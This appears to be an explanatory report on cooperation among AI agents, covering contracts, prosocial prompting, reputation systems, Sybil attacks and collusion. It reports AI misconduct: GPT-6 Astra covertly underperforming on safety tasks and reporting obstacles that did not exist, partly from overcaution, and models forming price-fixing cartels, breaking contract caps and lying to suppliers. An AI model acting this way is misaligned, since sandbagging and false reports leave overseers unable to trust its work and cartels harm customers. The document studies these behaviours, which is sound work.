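The total is largest, at 20 points, when both coders work hard, but this isn't an equilibrium, because either coder can get 12 points instead of 10 by slacking. The contract can't correct this, since it has to pay the same for careful and careless testing. In the best equilibrium, one coder works hard and the other slacks, for a total of 19. Reaching it takes some coordination over who works hard. If both coders slack because each expects the other to work, the total is only 12.

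### Situations a contract can't tell apart

Hidden effort is one reason a contract may be *incomplete*, meaning that it treats situations the same even though the parties should act differently in them. Oliver Hart and other economists have studied several other reasons. Writing a clause for every unlikely event costs more than it is worth, some events are too complex to describe, and a clause may be too expensive to enforce. Sometimes the parties leave a term vague on purpose.

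Suppose half of coder A's modules are risky because they handle card numbers. Reviewing a risky module by hand costs coder A 2 credits and saves the other agents 5. Reviewing a safe module costs coder A 1 credit and saves the others nothing. Coder A should review only the risky modules, which would give the agents as a group an average net gain of 1.5 credits per module. Coder A knows which modules are risky, but the contract can depend only on whether a review took place.

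| Payment for each review | What a selfish coder reviews | Average total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Nothing | 0 |
| Between 1 and 2 | Safe modules only | −0.5 |
| Above 2 | Every module | 1 |

No payment leads coder A to review only the risky modules. Asking it which modules are risky doesn't help either, because any payment that makes it willing to review a risky module also makes it worthwhile to call a safe one risky. The best available rule therefore loses 0.5 credits per module.

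Huang and colleagues generalize this. Let ω be the true state of the world, for instance whether a module is risky. A rule M can respond only to groups of states that the contract can tell apart. W*(ω) is the largest possible total payoff in state ω, and W_M(ω) is the total in the best equilibrium that self-interested agents have under the rule. The *cooperation gap* is the average difference,

Δ(M) = E[W*(ω) − W_M(ω)].

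By the theorem, the gap is above zero for every rule the designer may use, and it is at least p × γ, where p is the probability of the least likely state and γ is the smallest loss that any inefficient choice causes. In the example, p is 0.5 and γ is 1, the cost of reviewing a safe module, so the bound is 0.5 credits, which is exactly what the best payment rule loses.

The result depends almost entirely on one assumption, which Huang and colleagues call *strict incontractibility*. It requires that, under every permitted rule, there are some states in which no efficient outcome is an equilibrium. The rest of the proof takes a few lines, because a loss that is never negative and sometimes positive must be positive on average. A designer's main question is therefore whether the assumption holds. It can fail even when different states require different actions, because the agents' own interests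 might lead them to the right action in each state.

Huang and colleagues give two conditions that guarantee the assumption in a strict social dilemma, where defecting is dominant. The first is that an agent can defect and leave the same evidence as if it had cooperated. The rule then has to treat both cases alike, so the agent keeps its private gain from defecting. The second is that the designer can see the defection but can't punish or reward strongly enough to outweigh the gain from defecting.

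The theorem doesn't apply if the contract can distinguish everything that matters, or if it can make unlimited payments that depend on the right outcome. Suppose that skipping the review of a risky module saves coder A 2 credits but leads to a visible data breach once in 100 cases. A fine of more than 200 credits per breach would then make coder A review the risky modules and leave the safe ones alone. But if coder A has only 100 credits, it loses at most 1 credit on average to the fine, which is less than it saves by skipping the review.

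Economists disagree about how often incomplete contracts are a real obstacle. Huang and colleagues discuss an objection by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, who showed that parties unable to describe future events can still do as well as with a complete contract, provided they can forecast the possible payoffs and commit never to renegotiate. Critics reply that real parties can rarely do either. Software agents might be able to commit more easily, since a program can refuse all later changes, but they would then be unable to correct any mistake in the original contract.

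### How prosocial agents would close the gap

An agent that cares about the total needs no payment to do the right thing where nobody can check. Huang and colleagues describe such a *prosocial* agent as one that maximizes

u + λW,

where u is its own payoff, W is everyone's total payoff including its own, and λ is how much the total counts. A selfish agent has λ = 0. In the coders' original testing game, a coder tests without payment if λ is above 1, which is the same threshold as a share of one third in Abels and colleagues' formula.

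In the review example, reviewing a risky module changes coder A's utility by −2 + 3λ, which is positive if λ is above two thirds. Reviewing a safe module changes it by −1 − λ, which is always negative. A coder who is prosocial enough therefore makes the efficient choice in both cases, using information that isn't in the contract.

Huang and colleagues prove that enough prosociality generally makes an efficient outcome an equilibrium, provided the agents can identify that outcome. Giving every agent the same degree of prosociality, λ, never removes an efficient equilibrium that selfish agents had. Neither result guarantees that agents will find the efficient equilibrium, and both assume that all agents are prosocial.

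### Selfish and prosocial models under contract

Huang and colleagues then tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B on prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts adapted from GT-HarmBench. Each model played against a copy of itself. In some runs, the players first negotiated a contract. A *prose contract* was ordinary text, and the prompt told the players that nobody would enforce it. For a *code contract*, another model turned the agreed text into a program that could replace a player's action, impose a fine or transfer points, but couldn't detect effort.

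The players were told to maximize their own payoff, told to maximize the group's total payoff, or given neither goal. The table shows how often they reached the outcome with the largest total when effort was hidden, averaged over the five models.

| Game and contract | Selfish prompt | No added goal | Prosocial prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, none | 0% | 9% | 99.5% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, prose | 10% | 89% | 100% |
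| Prisoner's dilemma, code | 39% | 87% | 99.9% |
| Stag hunt, none | 15% | 28% | 100% |
| Stag hunt, prose | 17% | 94% | 99.5% |
| Stag hunt, code | 32% | 82% | 98% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, code contracts got selfish agents to cooperate 82% of the time, but both agents made a high effort in only 39% of plays. They still earned 63% of what prosocial agents earned without a contract, and 87% in the stag hunt. When Huang and colleagues removed the hidden effort, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents under code contracts shrank from about 60 percentage points to 16, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. Prosociality therefore mostly substitutes for a contract that covers everything, but complements one that leaves something out.

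The comparison makes prosocial agents look better than a designer should expect. Their prompt told them to maximize the same total the experiment used to score them, and they could see the payoffs. A result near 100% shows that models follow a clear instruction to maximize a stated number, but not that training can produce a disposition that persists when the instruction is missing or when the best outcome for the group is hard to work out.

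Contracts did better in the middle column, where the models had no added goal. Models that had signed a contract reached the best outcome in 82% to 94% of plays, although nobody could check their effort. Prose contracts did at least as well as code contracts. The models may have been following instructions again, since a sample prompt told the players to honour their commitment. In this experiment, contracts failed mainly among agents told to be selfish, and an agent that represents one company against another may well have such instructions.

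Huang and colleagues also estimated each model's λ from its play in the simpler games, without a contract or an added goal. It was 0.11 for GPT-5.4 and zero for GPT-5.4 mini, Gemma and Grok, so none of the four differed detectably from a selfish player. GPT-4o, the oldest of the five and the only one that doesn't reason before answering, had an estimate of at least 4.1. Huang and colleagues conclude that most models won't close the gap unless someone makes them prosocial. But three of the models with estimates near zero chose high effort in at least 86% of prisoner's dilemmas once they had a contract, enforced or not, so estimates from games without contracts are a poor guide to how a model behaves under one.

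### Fishing under rules the agents wrote

The second experiment let the agents write rules for a longer task. Five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to the limit. If the agents leave 50 tons, the lake refills, so each can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. The agents could propose rules every month and adopt one by majority vote. In half of the runs, the stock multiplied by 1.5 or 2.5 at random instead of doubling, so no fixed catch was right every month.

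Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons (the maximum possible catch with steady growth was 600) and made the lake's fish stock last four months longer. Prose contracts added about 30 tons. Code contracts reduced the catch by 28 tons when growth was steady and made no clear difference when it was random.

The agents often set their contract caps far too low, even with steady growth, when the right rule for a full lake is simply "10 tons each". Among selfish agents, the lake lasted 8.3 months on average with code contracts and 6.2 without a contract, but the score for how fully they used it fell from 0.84 to 0.65. Prosocial agents also set their caps too low. In three of five runs with random growth, GPT-4o agents ended up with about 1 ton each per month, although a full lake can supply more than 6 tons each and still refill, even in a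 month of slow growth.

The agents then seldom corrected these rules. They renegotiated code contracts in only 12% of the rounds in which the contracts were provably wasteful. An emergency cap for a nearly empty lake stayed in force after the lake had recovered. The theorem doesn't explain these losses, because they didn't come from hidden information and the agents could have written a better contract. An owner can probably avoid much of this by giving each emergency rule an expiry date, after which the agents have to vote again.

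Selfish agents still tried to exceed the cap in 28% of rounds under code contracts, compared with 39% under prose contracts. The program enforcing the code contracts cut their catch down to the limit. Some of the attempts may have been careless, but they show that agents could exceed the cap if this enforcement failed.

A smaller test suggests that agents break contracts less often when told that someone will enforce them. Huang and colleagues gave Grok 4.1 Fast the same fixed contract each time and changed only whether the prompt said that someone would enforce it. In the one-shot games, Grok broke the contract in 4% of cases with that statement and 27% without it. In the fishing game, the rates were 51% and 85%. The fishing contract allowed each agent only 3 tons a month, which created a strong incentive to break it. The test covered only one model.

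### A model that withheld effort

In November 2026, OpenAI described a case of hidden effort in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Staff had noticed that the GPT-6 Astra model gave up on working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. OpenAI then gave it matching pairs of programming tasks, with one version presented as safety research and the other as research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. OpenAI's monitors had not flagged the original sessions as misaligned.

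A contract that paid Astra for submitting its work would have paid it in full even when it quietly did less. OpenAI found the shortfall only by comparing many matched tasks, because no single submission would have revealed it. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, in one test a grader used in training scored quietly doing less above both openly refusing and completing the task. OpenAI doesn't know whether this grader caused the behaviour.

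However, Astra doesn't seem to have held back effort to save itself work. After OpenAI removed every run in which the model's reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt, the gap fell to less than one percentage point. Telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger. The simplest explanation is that Astra was too cautious about tasks that looked dangerous, such as training a model to evade monitoring. Its concern for others may have been part of the cause, so a well-meaning disposition doesn't guarantee that a model will try its hardest or admit when it doesn't.

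### Whether to start with the agents or the rules

Huang and colleagues argue that developers must build prosocial agents because rules alone can't produce the efficient outcome. The argument is strong when the hidden part of the work matters a lot and all the agents are prosocial, but much weaker when some agents are selfish. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can make the lake collapse, and that such an agent gains most when nobody else is exploiting the group.

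Even if the lake survives, the prosocial agents may lose most of the catch, because they value a ton of fish the same whoever gets it. If one selfish agent takes 40 tons from a full lake every month, the other four maximize the total catch by taking only 2.5 tons each, so that 50 tons remain. Over a year, the total is still the maximum, but the selfish agent gets 480 tons and each of the others gets 30. To avoid this, an agent must also care about fairness or stop cooperating with anyone who exploits it.

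Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect each other's code for a prosocial instruction before agreeing to cooperate. But a prompt doesn't fully reveal a model's dispositions. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) distinguishes models that cooperate because it benefits them from models that value the welfare of others, and proposes experiments in which the two would behave differently. The distinction matters because a model that cooperates only for its own benefit can be expected to slack when its effort is hidden.

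The case for starting with rules is that they don't depend on anyone's good intentions. Tewolde and colleagues warn that prosocial prompting or training may not withstand real incentives or greater capabilities. Payments can work even where goodwill is missing. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), some capable models withheld information that other agents needed, even though they could send it with no loss to themselves. Paying agents $1,000 for each truthful message, a tenth of what a task was worth, more than doubled the performance of OpenAI's o3 and raised that of GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 by 50% to 80%. This result supports rules only for actions that someone can verify, because the truthfulness of messages could be verified in that experiment.

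Good contracts are also harder to write when the agents' positions differ. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), which compares contracts ranging from plain language to code, reports that models bargain poorly in asymmetric settings. Equal caps were an obvious choice for the fishing agents because their roles were identical, but a planner and a coder would first have to agree on how much each one's work is worth.

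Where to start depends on who controls the agents. A single owner, such as the payment-page company, can first try prompting its agents to share a goal, which was enough on its own in Huang and colleagues' games. A marketplace has to start with contracts on what it can observe and accept that some agents will slack on the rest.

Either of them can also make more of the work observable. In the game with hidden effort, a coder gains 2 points by slacking while the other works hard. If someone examines one module in ten closely enough to recognise low effort, a fine of more than 20 points makes high effort a dominant strategy. The company then loses only what it spends on the examinations, which it can compare with what it would lose from slacking.

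## Reputation systems and the problem of identity

A marketplace that can't fine an agent for careless work can still warn the agent's future customers. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reputation system as one that collects, aggregates and spreads information about agents' past behaviour. Its designer has to decide what the system records, who reports it, how the reports become a score or a description, and what a bad score leads to. For coding agents, a marketplace might ask buyers whether each module passed their tests, publish each agent's pass rate over its last twenty jobs, and let buyers choose whom to hire. An agent that does careless work would then lose future jobs.

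### Helping agents that helped others

In *direct reciprocity*, agents respond to how they have treated each other. For example, two coding agents that keep working together can punish each other for skipping tests. In *indirect reciprocity*, an agent helps those that have helped others, so this mechanism can work among agents that never meet twice.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, analyse this with a donation game. In each round, agents form random pairs, and one agent in each pair can pay c to give the other a benefit b, which is larger than c. The agents then swap roles and get new partners. Suppose each agent helps only those who have never refused, and let γ be the weight an agent gives to each round relative to the one before. An agent that always helps expects

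−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

An agent that refuses gets no more help and ends up with 0, so helping is at least as good if γ ≥ c/b. If the agents have no public information about who refused, or if everyone knows which round is the last, the only subgame perfect equilibrium is for everyone to refuse.

The effect of a reputation system also depends on its scoring rule. The simplest score, the *image score*, is the number of times an agent has helped minus the number of times it has refused. Suppose four agents review each other's code, all start at zero, and everyone refuses agents with a score below zero. If one agent refuses the first request, its score falls to −1. If the next agent refuses it in response, that agent's score also falls to −1, so the others will refuse that agent too. A *standing* rule avoids this by marking an agent as bad only if it refuses someone in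 good standing.

| Event | Image score | Standing rule |
|---|---|---|
| D refuses to help C, who has done nothing wrong | D falls to −1 | D becomes bad |
| D asks A for help, and A refuses | A falls to −1 | A stays good |
| A asks B for help | B refuses and falls to −1 | B helps and stays good |

Under the image score, agent A loses a review worth 3 credits because it punished D, and the refusals spread to B. A would have done better to pay 1 credit to help D, but then D would have escaped punishment. Tewolde and colleagues call agents that help everyone second-order free riders, because they leave the punishing to others.

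A standing rule requires more information, because B has to know about D's first refusal. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), Hilbe and colleagues showed that the "leading eight", a family of such rules, can become unstable when agents' observations differ. Language models may also handle the extra information badly, as they did with CoopEval's fuller records.

### Starting again under a new name

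All these rules depend on a bad record staying with the agent that earned it. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when people on the internet can change their names freely. In their game, two players who cooperate get 1 point each and two who defect get 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. With fixed names, a rule that punishes a defector for one round is enough to sustain cooperation. When players can change names, a player can defect, take a new name and defect again, earning 2 points a round for as long as others trust newcomers. Security researchers call this *whitewashing*.

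If the players all agreed to stop cooperating for good after any single defection, one mistake would end cooperation for everyone. Friedman and Resnick's alternative imposes dues on newcomers. A newcomer has to cooperate with established players, who defect against it with probability q.

Suppose a share α of the players leaves each round and new ones replace them. A cheat gains 1 point now and, if it is still playing next round, starts again as a newcomer. That costs it 2 points whenever an established player collects dues from it, and it also loses its own chance to collect a point from a newcomer. In a large population with few mistakes, cheating doesn't pay if

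(1 − α)(2 − α)q ≥ 1.

If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players must exploit newcomers about 58% of the time. The average payoff is 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round, so here it is 0.95 points instead of 1. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. The loss grows with turnover, reaching 14% if a quarter leave each round, so it could be large on a marketplace where companies register a new agent for every job.

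Charging an entry fee for each name avoids mistreating newcomers, but a fee high enough to deter rich players may keep out poor ones. Friedman and Resnick prefer an intermediary that gives each person only one name per marketplace, using encryption so that even the intermediary doesn't learn which name belongs to whom. Anyone can still join under an ordinary name, but others have no reason to trust it.

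### One owner with many names

An agent's owner can also use many names at once. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, named this attack and showed that a network without a central authority can't prevent it under realistic conditions. One defence is to make every name solve a computational puzzle at the same time. But an attacker with fifty times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass as fifty participants. If the network also accepts any name that fifty accepted names vouch for, those fifty can vouch for as many new names as the attacker likes.

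Sybil attacks already occur among AI agents. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on blockchains and recording feedback about them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined agents on Ethereum that offered a service and had both suspicious and ordinary ratings. Removing the ratings it flagged as Sybil feedback lowered these agents' median score by 15.9 points. *AgentValve* (2026) cites a median cost between $0.0027 and $0.055, depending on the blockchain, to raise an agent's score above a trust threshold.

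Ratings are harder to fake if they depend on who paid whom. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses 66 million payments by agents, worth $6.1 million in total, to rate sellers separately for each buyer. One of its methods treats payments as pipes of limited capacity and measures how much could flow to a seller from the part of the market that the buyer already trusts. Fake customers who only pay each other add nothing to this flow. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method that compares buyers with similar purchases.

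AgentValve also limits how much trust can flow between agents, and it describes a new attack on this design. A hostile buyer can route payments through honest agents and then leave bad feedback, which uses up the capacity that honest payments need. Ratings that differ between buyers may be hard to combine with a standing rule, which works best when everyone agrees on who is in good standing.

### What to attach to a name

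The problem of many names is easier to solve if someone identifiable is responsible for each one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes giving each human principal at most one root credential and linking all of that person's agents to it. A marketplace could then disregard a hundred endorsements from one principal and count a principal's bad record against that person's next agent. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) requires agents' owners to prove their own legal identity. This makes new identities harder to obtain, though an owner could still set up another company.

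Binding also helps when the software changes. An owner can replace the model behind a well-rated name, or rewrite its prompt, and the rating then describes an agent that no longer exists. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, point out that classic reputation scores assume stable identities, and propose linking the responsible user, the agent's code and an accountable identity. A marketplace could show one record for the current version of the agent and another for its owner. The agent's record would help predict how well it will work, so the marketplace should reset it, at least partly, after every substantial change. The owner's record would carry over through those changes, so the owner would still have a reason to behave well.

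A deposit works even if nobody knows who owns the agent. *SYLVA* (2026) describes a market that randomly checks 5% to 10% of jobs, takes part of an agent's deposit for faulty work, and deactivates the agent when too little remains. As with fines for skimped work, the penalty has to be large enough to make up for the jobs that nobody checks. Taking a new name doesn't help a cheat, who would have to pay a new deposit. But deposits exclude agents with little money, as entry fees do, and they can hurt innocent agents. *SYLVA* lists an attack in which a planner sends corrupted instructions so that the agents working for it fail their checks and lose their deposits.

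Neither remedy stops an owner from building a good record and then exploiting it, which *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) calls *oscillation*. To prevent this, the marketplace has to limit how much an agent can gain by cheating once, for instance by capping the size of its jobs.

### Language models that rate and gossip

Ren and colleagues tested their reputation system, RepuNet, on groups of 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. After each encounter, an agent described its partner's reputation in words and scored it from −1 to 1. The agent could also gossip about the partner and decide whether to deal with it again. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, and invested money with each other. The table shows how often they cooperated in the last five rounds.

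| What the agents could do | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Rate only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added little once the agents could rate each other. In the energy-saving game, about 90% of the gossip was positive, so it probably gave little warning of bad partners. Ren and colleagues had also made some agents prosocial from the start, which gave the others partners worth cooperating with. Each agent also had to describe its own reputation, which may have prompted it to behave better.

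The gossip experiments by Zhu and colleagues are a stricter test of incentives, because every agent was prompted to pursue its own interest and no two agents met twice. After each turn of the donation game, the recipient sent everyone a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Agents running on six of the eight models never helped without these messages. When the messages were sent, agents helped between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model.

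The models that reason before answering followed the theory most closely. They mostly refused to help when they knew the game would end, even with gossip, whereas some other models kept helping. They also criticised agents that refused, while the other models mostly commented neutrally. Each agent had only four turns as a donor, judging by the image scores, so we don't know whether this cooperation would have lasted.

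Zhu and colleagues then added two agents that always refused to cooperate, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than these two because they compared the gossip with their own experience. Replacing the gossip with a 1 or a 0 sharply reduced cooperation unless the prompt explained which number was good. With some models, cooperation stayed lower even with that explanation.

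These results look much better than CoopEval's, where reputation was the least effective of the four kinds of rule. One likely reason is that a message such as "this agent refused a reliable partner" includes a judgement, which CoopEval's lists of past actions lacked. Future payoffs also counted for more in the gossip experiments, which used a discount factor of γ = 0.99, while most of CoopEval used a 0.8 chance of another round.

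### Why longer histories lowered cooperation

Showing agents a list of past actions can do harm even when their partners never change. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open-weight models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds with the same partners. They varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80. The agents were told that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, and were prompted to aim for long-term rewards. The experiment tests direct reciprocity, but designers of reputation systems must also decide how much history to show.

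Cooperation fell as the history grew longer in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, it stayed at 95% or more. The table gives the rates for five combinations.

| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3% | 93% | 58% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 12B, trust game | 1% | 51% | 32% | 10% |
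| Llama 4 Scout, public goods | 4% | 83% | 63% | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, public goods | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When Liu and colleagues paired agents with short and long memories in the trust game, the agents with long memories cooperated less. With Llama 4 Scout, the difference was 28 percentage points. They suggest that a single defection leads to retaliation, and that an agent with a long memory keeps seeing both for many rounds, which leads to further defection. An agent that sees only two rounds soon loses sight of them.

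The researchers tested three explanations more directly. One was that models cope badly with long prompts. To check this, they kept the prompt at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds in which everyone cooperated. Cooperation in the trust game recovered substantially in all five models tested, so length alone isn't the cause. This doesn't show that the agents misjudged their real histories, because any agent that repays cooperation should cooperate more after reading 78 friendly rounds.

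Another explanation, that written reasoning reduces cooperation by giving a model room to list past betrayals, fits some models but not others. With 80 rounds of history, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 7% of trust-game rounds when it reasoned in writing and in all of them when it didn't. Gemma, however, scored about 6 points per round in the same game with reasoning and about 4, the score for mutual defection, without it.

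The remaining explanation was that long histories draw the models' attention away from the future. With long histories, the models used words about trust and working together less often in their written reasoning than with short ones, but used words about risk and betrayal about as often. Liu and colleagues then trained Mistral 7B on selected examples of long-term reasoning about the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rate rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which it had not been trained on.

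This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it. Because 98% of the selected examples ended in cooperation, the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead. The trained model would also need testing against a partner that exploits it, because an agent that cooperates whatever its partner's record shows gives others no reason to behave well.

All seven models are much less capable than today's best models, so a current model might cope better with a long record. A marketplace can avoid much of the risk by keeping the full history itself and showing agents only a partner's current standing. Cutting the history to two rounds would be a mistake, because an agent could then cheat every third round and look honest to its next partner.

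### Filtering agents by reputation

The owner of a scaffold can also use reputation only to decide which agents get work. In *DRF*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with teams of 6, 12 or 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-R1. They prompted some agents to give precise answers, some to give vague answers and some to give mostly wrong answers. The agents rated each other's solutions, and a controlling agent chose agents based on their reputation and cost, with a bonus for those it had rarely tried.

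An agent's reputation r starts at 0.5. If its average rating w reaches a threshold, r rises by 0.1 × w × (1 − r). If not, r falls by 0.1 × w × r. Lou and colleagues say that worse work leads to a larger fall, but under their printed formula it leads to a smaller one. At r = 0.5, a rating of 0.5 would lower r by 0.025, while a rating of 0.1 would lower it by only 0.005. Replacing w with 1 − w in the second formula would fix this.

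On a set of programming problems, the filtered teams solved 84% to 93% at the first attempt, 3 to 5 percentage points more than the best competing method. On logic puzzles, they led by 2 to 4 points. These results show that the ratings can identify agents prompted to work badly, but not that reputation makes an agent work better. None of the weak agents tried to deceive its raters.

Agents whose reputation passes 0.9 are exempt from further checks, so a strategic agent could work well until then and skimp afterwards. The weights given to raters are also too similar to stop a Sybil attack. Each rating counts in proportion to e^r, which is 2.46 for a rater with a reputation of 0.9 and 1.65 for a new one, so two new names outweigh one trusted rater. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a safer rule, in which second-hand reports can adjust an agent's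 own experience of a partner but never outweigh it. This protects an agent that has already dealt with the partner, but one that has not must still rely on others' reports.

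## Collusion and other ways agents exploit the rules

If two raters with different owners agree to praise each other, they can distort a reputation system as much as one owner using two identities, because the system counts their ratings as independent opinions. Auctions are also vulnerable to collusion, since the proofs that honest bidding is a bidder's best strategy don't cover bidders who coordinate.

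### Telling the departures apart

An agent can depart from the designer's intention because it made a mistake, acted for its own benefit, colluded with other agents, or ignored the rules. These problems have different remedies, but a strange bid or price is rarely enough to tell which one occurred.

| Departure | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Misplay | A seller charges less than its own cost | The agent would have earned more by playing as intended |
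| Individual gaming | Coder A exaggerates its curve | The agent gains even when everyone else plays as intended |
| Collusion | Bidders agree to keep a price low | The agents gain as a group, and they exchange promises or punish whoever breaks ranks |
| Action outside the rules | One coder locks another's account | The logs contain an action that the mechanism doesn't offer |

In *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B clearly played badly in a market with three sellers. It kept lowering its price over 300 rounds and ended well below cost.

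When Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity, their behavior was closer to individual gaming than to collusion. To get their own jobs through, the agents wrote programs that polled the system 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Polling more often helps one agent if the others poll less, but it ruins the queue when they all do it. The agents could not coordinate, so a cap on each agent's requests would probably have been enough to prevent this.

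Bidding mistakes can look like collusion. If three bidders each bid a few dollars below their values, the price falls much as it would if they had agreed to do so. GPT-4o bid this way in Zhu and colleagues' auctions, apparently out of habit and without any agreement. A designer can test for collusion by placing the suspected bidder among scripted bidders that always bid their true values. A mistaken bidder will still bid too low there, but a colluding bidder will have no partners to coordinate with.

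Agents can also cooperate without colluding. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) classifies messages between simulated shops. To count as explicit collusion, a message must propose or accept specific terms for what the shops sell, and it must be harmful to outsiders such as customers. Proposing a minimum retail price qualifies, but proposing a pooled order from a supplier doesn't. A message that only hints counts as tacit collusion if it would lead a reasonable competitor to change its retail strategy.

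### A bidding ring that nobody gains by leaving

In the second-price auction for a block of tokens, the values were 40 for coder A, 30 for coder B and 20 for the reviewer. With honest bids, coder A wins and pays 30. If the two losers agree to bid nothing, coder A still bids 40 but pays 0, and the company loses 30 credits. Coder A can give the other two 10 credits each and still gain 20, twice what it gains in an honest auction. Economists call a group of bidders that colludes this way a *bidding ring*.

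Coder B has no reason to break the agreement. To win, it would have to outbid coder A and pay 40 for a block worth 30 to it. An ascending clock auction gives the same result, because coder A stays in until the price reaches 40 whatever coder B does.

In a first-price auction, coder A pays its own bid, so it has to bid low to benefit from the ring. If it bids 1, coder B can bid 2 and gain 28. Coder A can protect itself only by bidding about 30, which removes the benefit of the ring. The economist Marc Robinson pointed out this difference between the formats in 1985.

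Designers face a trade-off because the formats in which language models bid best also protect a bidding ring. In the example, Coder A's honest bid removes any profit from cheating on the ring. A company that runs all the bidders and gives them no way to communicate can reasonably choose a clock auction. On a marketplace where the bidders know each other, a first-price auction may be safer, even though the models will bid less accurately.

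The first-price auction loses some of this advantage if the same agents keep meeting. Suppose that each auction has a probability δ of being followed by another, and that coder A bids almost nothing and pays the other two 10 credits each time. If coder B outbids it once, coder B gains about 30. The ring then breaks up, and coder B gets nothing in later auctions. Staying in the ring is worth 10/(1 − δ), so coder B stays if

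10/(1 − δ) ≥ 30,

or δ ≥ 2/3. Coder A is tempted to keep the payments for itself. That would give it 40 once and 10 in each later auction, compared with 20 every time if it pays, and it also prefers to pay if δ ≥ 2/3.

A ring doesn't always waste resources. In this example, coder A still gets the block, as it should, and the company loses only credits it issued itself. The danger is greater in a reverse auction, where the company pays the winner. Suppose writing a script would cost three agents 3, 5 and 8 credits. If the two expensive ones agree to ask for 100, the company pays 100 for a job that costs 3, so it needs to set a maximum price beforehand.

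### Price-fixing by message

Language models readily form such agreements when they can talk. *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes simulated auctions in which three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded for eight rounds and could message each other. Every model tested used the messages to form cartels, agreeing on price floors and enforcing them.

Anthropic found the same in a game where three to eight agents acted as sellers and set prices for a product that each bought wholesale for 10. Each agent's goal was to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one warned in the first round that a price war would hurt everyone's margins. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

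The longest tests come from Andon Labs, a company that has AI models run real and simulated businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and is scored by its final bank balance. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other, but any price agreement they make is not binding.

| Model | Arena games | Conduct |
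|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 5 | Initiated every cartel |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same 5 | Accepted invitations |
| GPT-5.5 | The same 5 | Never accepted |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | Never took part |
| GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 | The same 4 | Did not collude |

The first three rows come from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude. But the share of its emails that proposed coordination was also more than twice as high. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, a gap that could be due to chance.

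In one run, Fable 5 rejected price-fixing as unethical and illegal, then later considered proposing it to a competitor because it could pass as "market stabilization". Despite the cartels, it finished behind both rivals in the arena.

The last three rows come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 suggests that a developer can remove the tendency to collude between versions. However, Andon Labs doesn't know what Anthropic changed, and the two versions also faced different rivals.

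All three of these models would pass a test that looked only for cartels, but each still exploited its suppliers on its own. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never been charged for.

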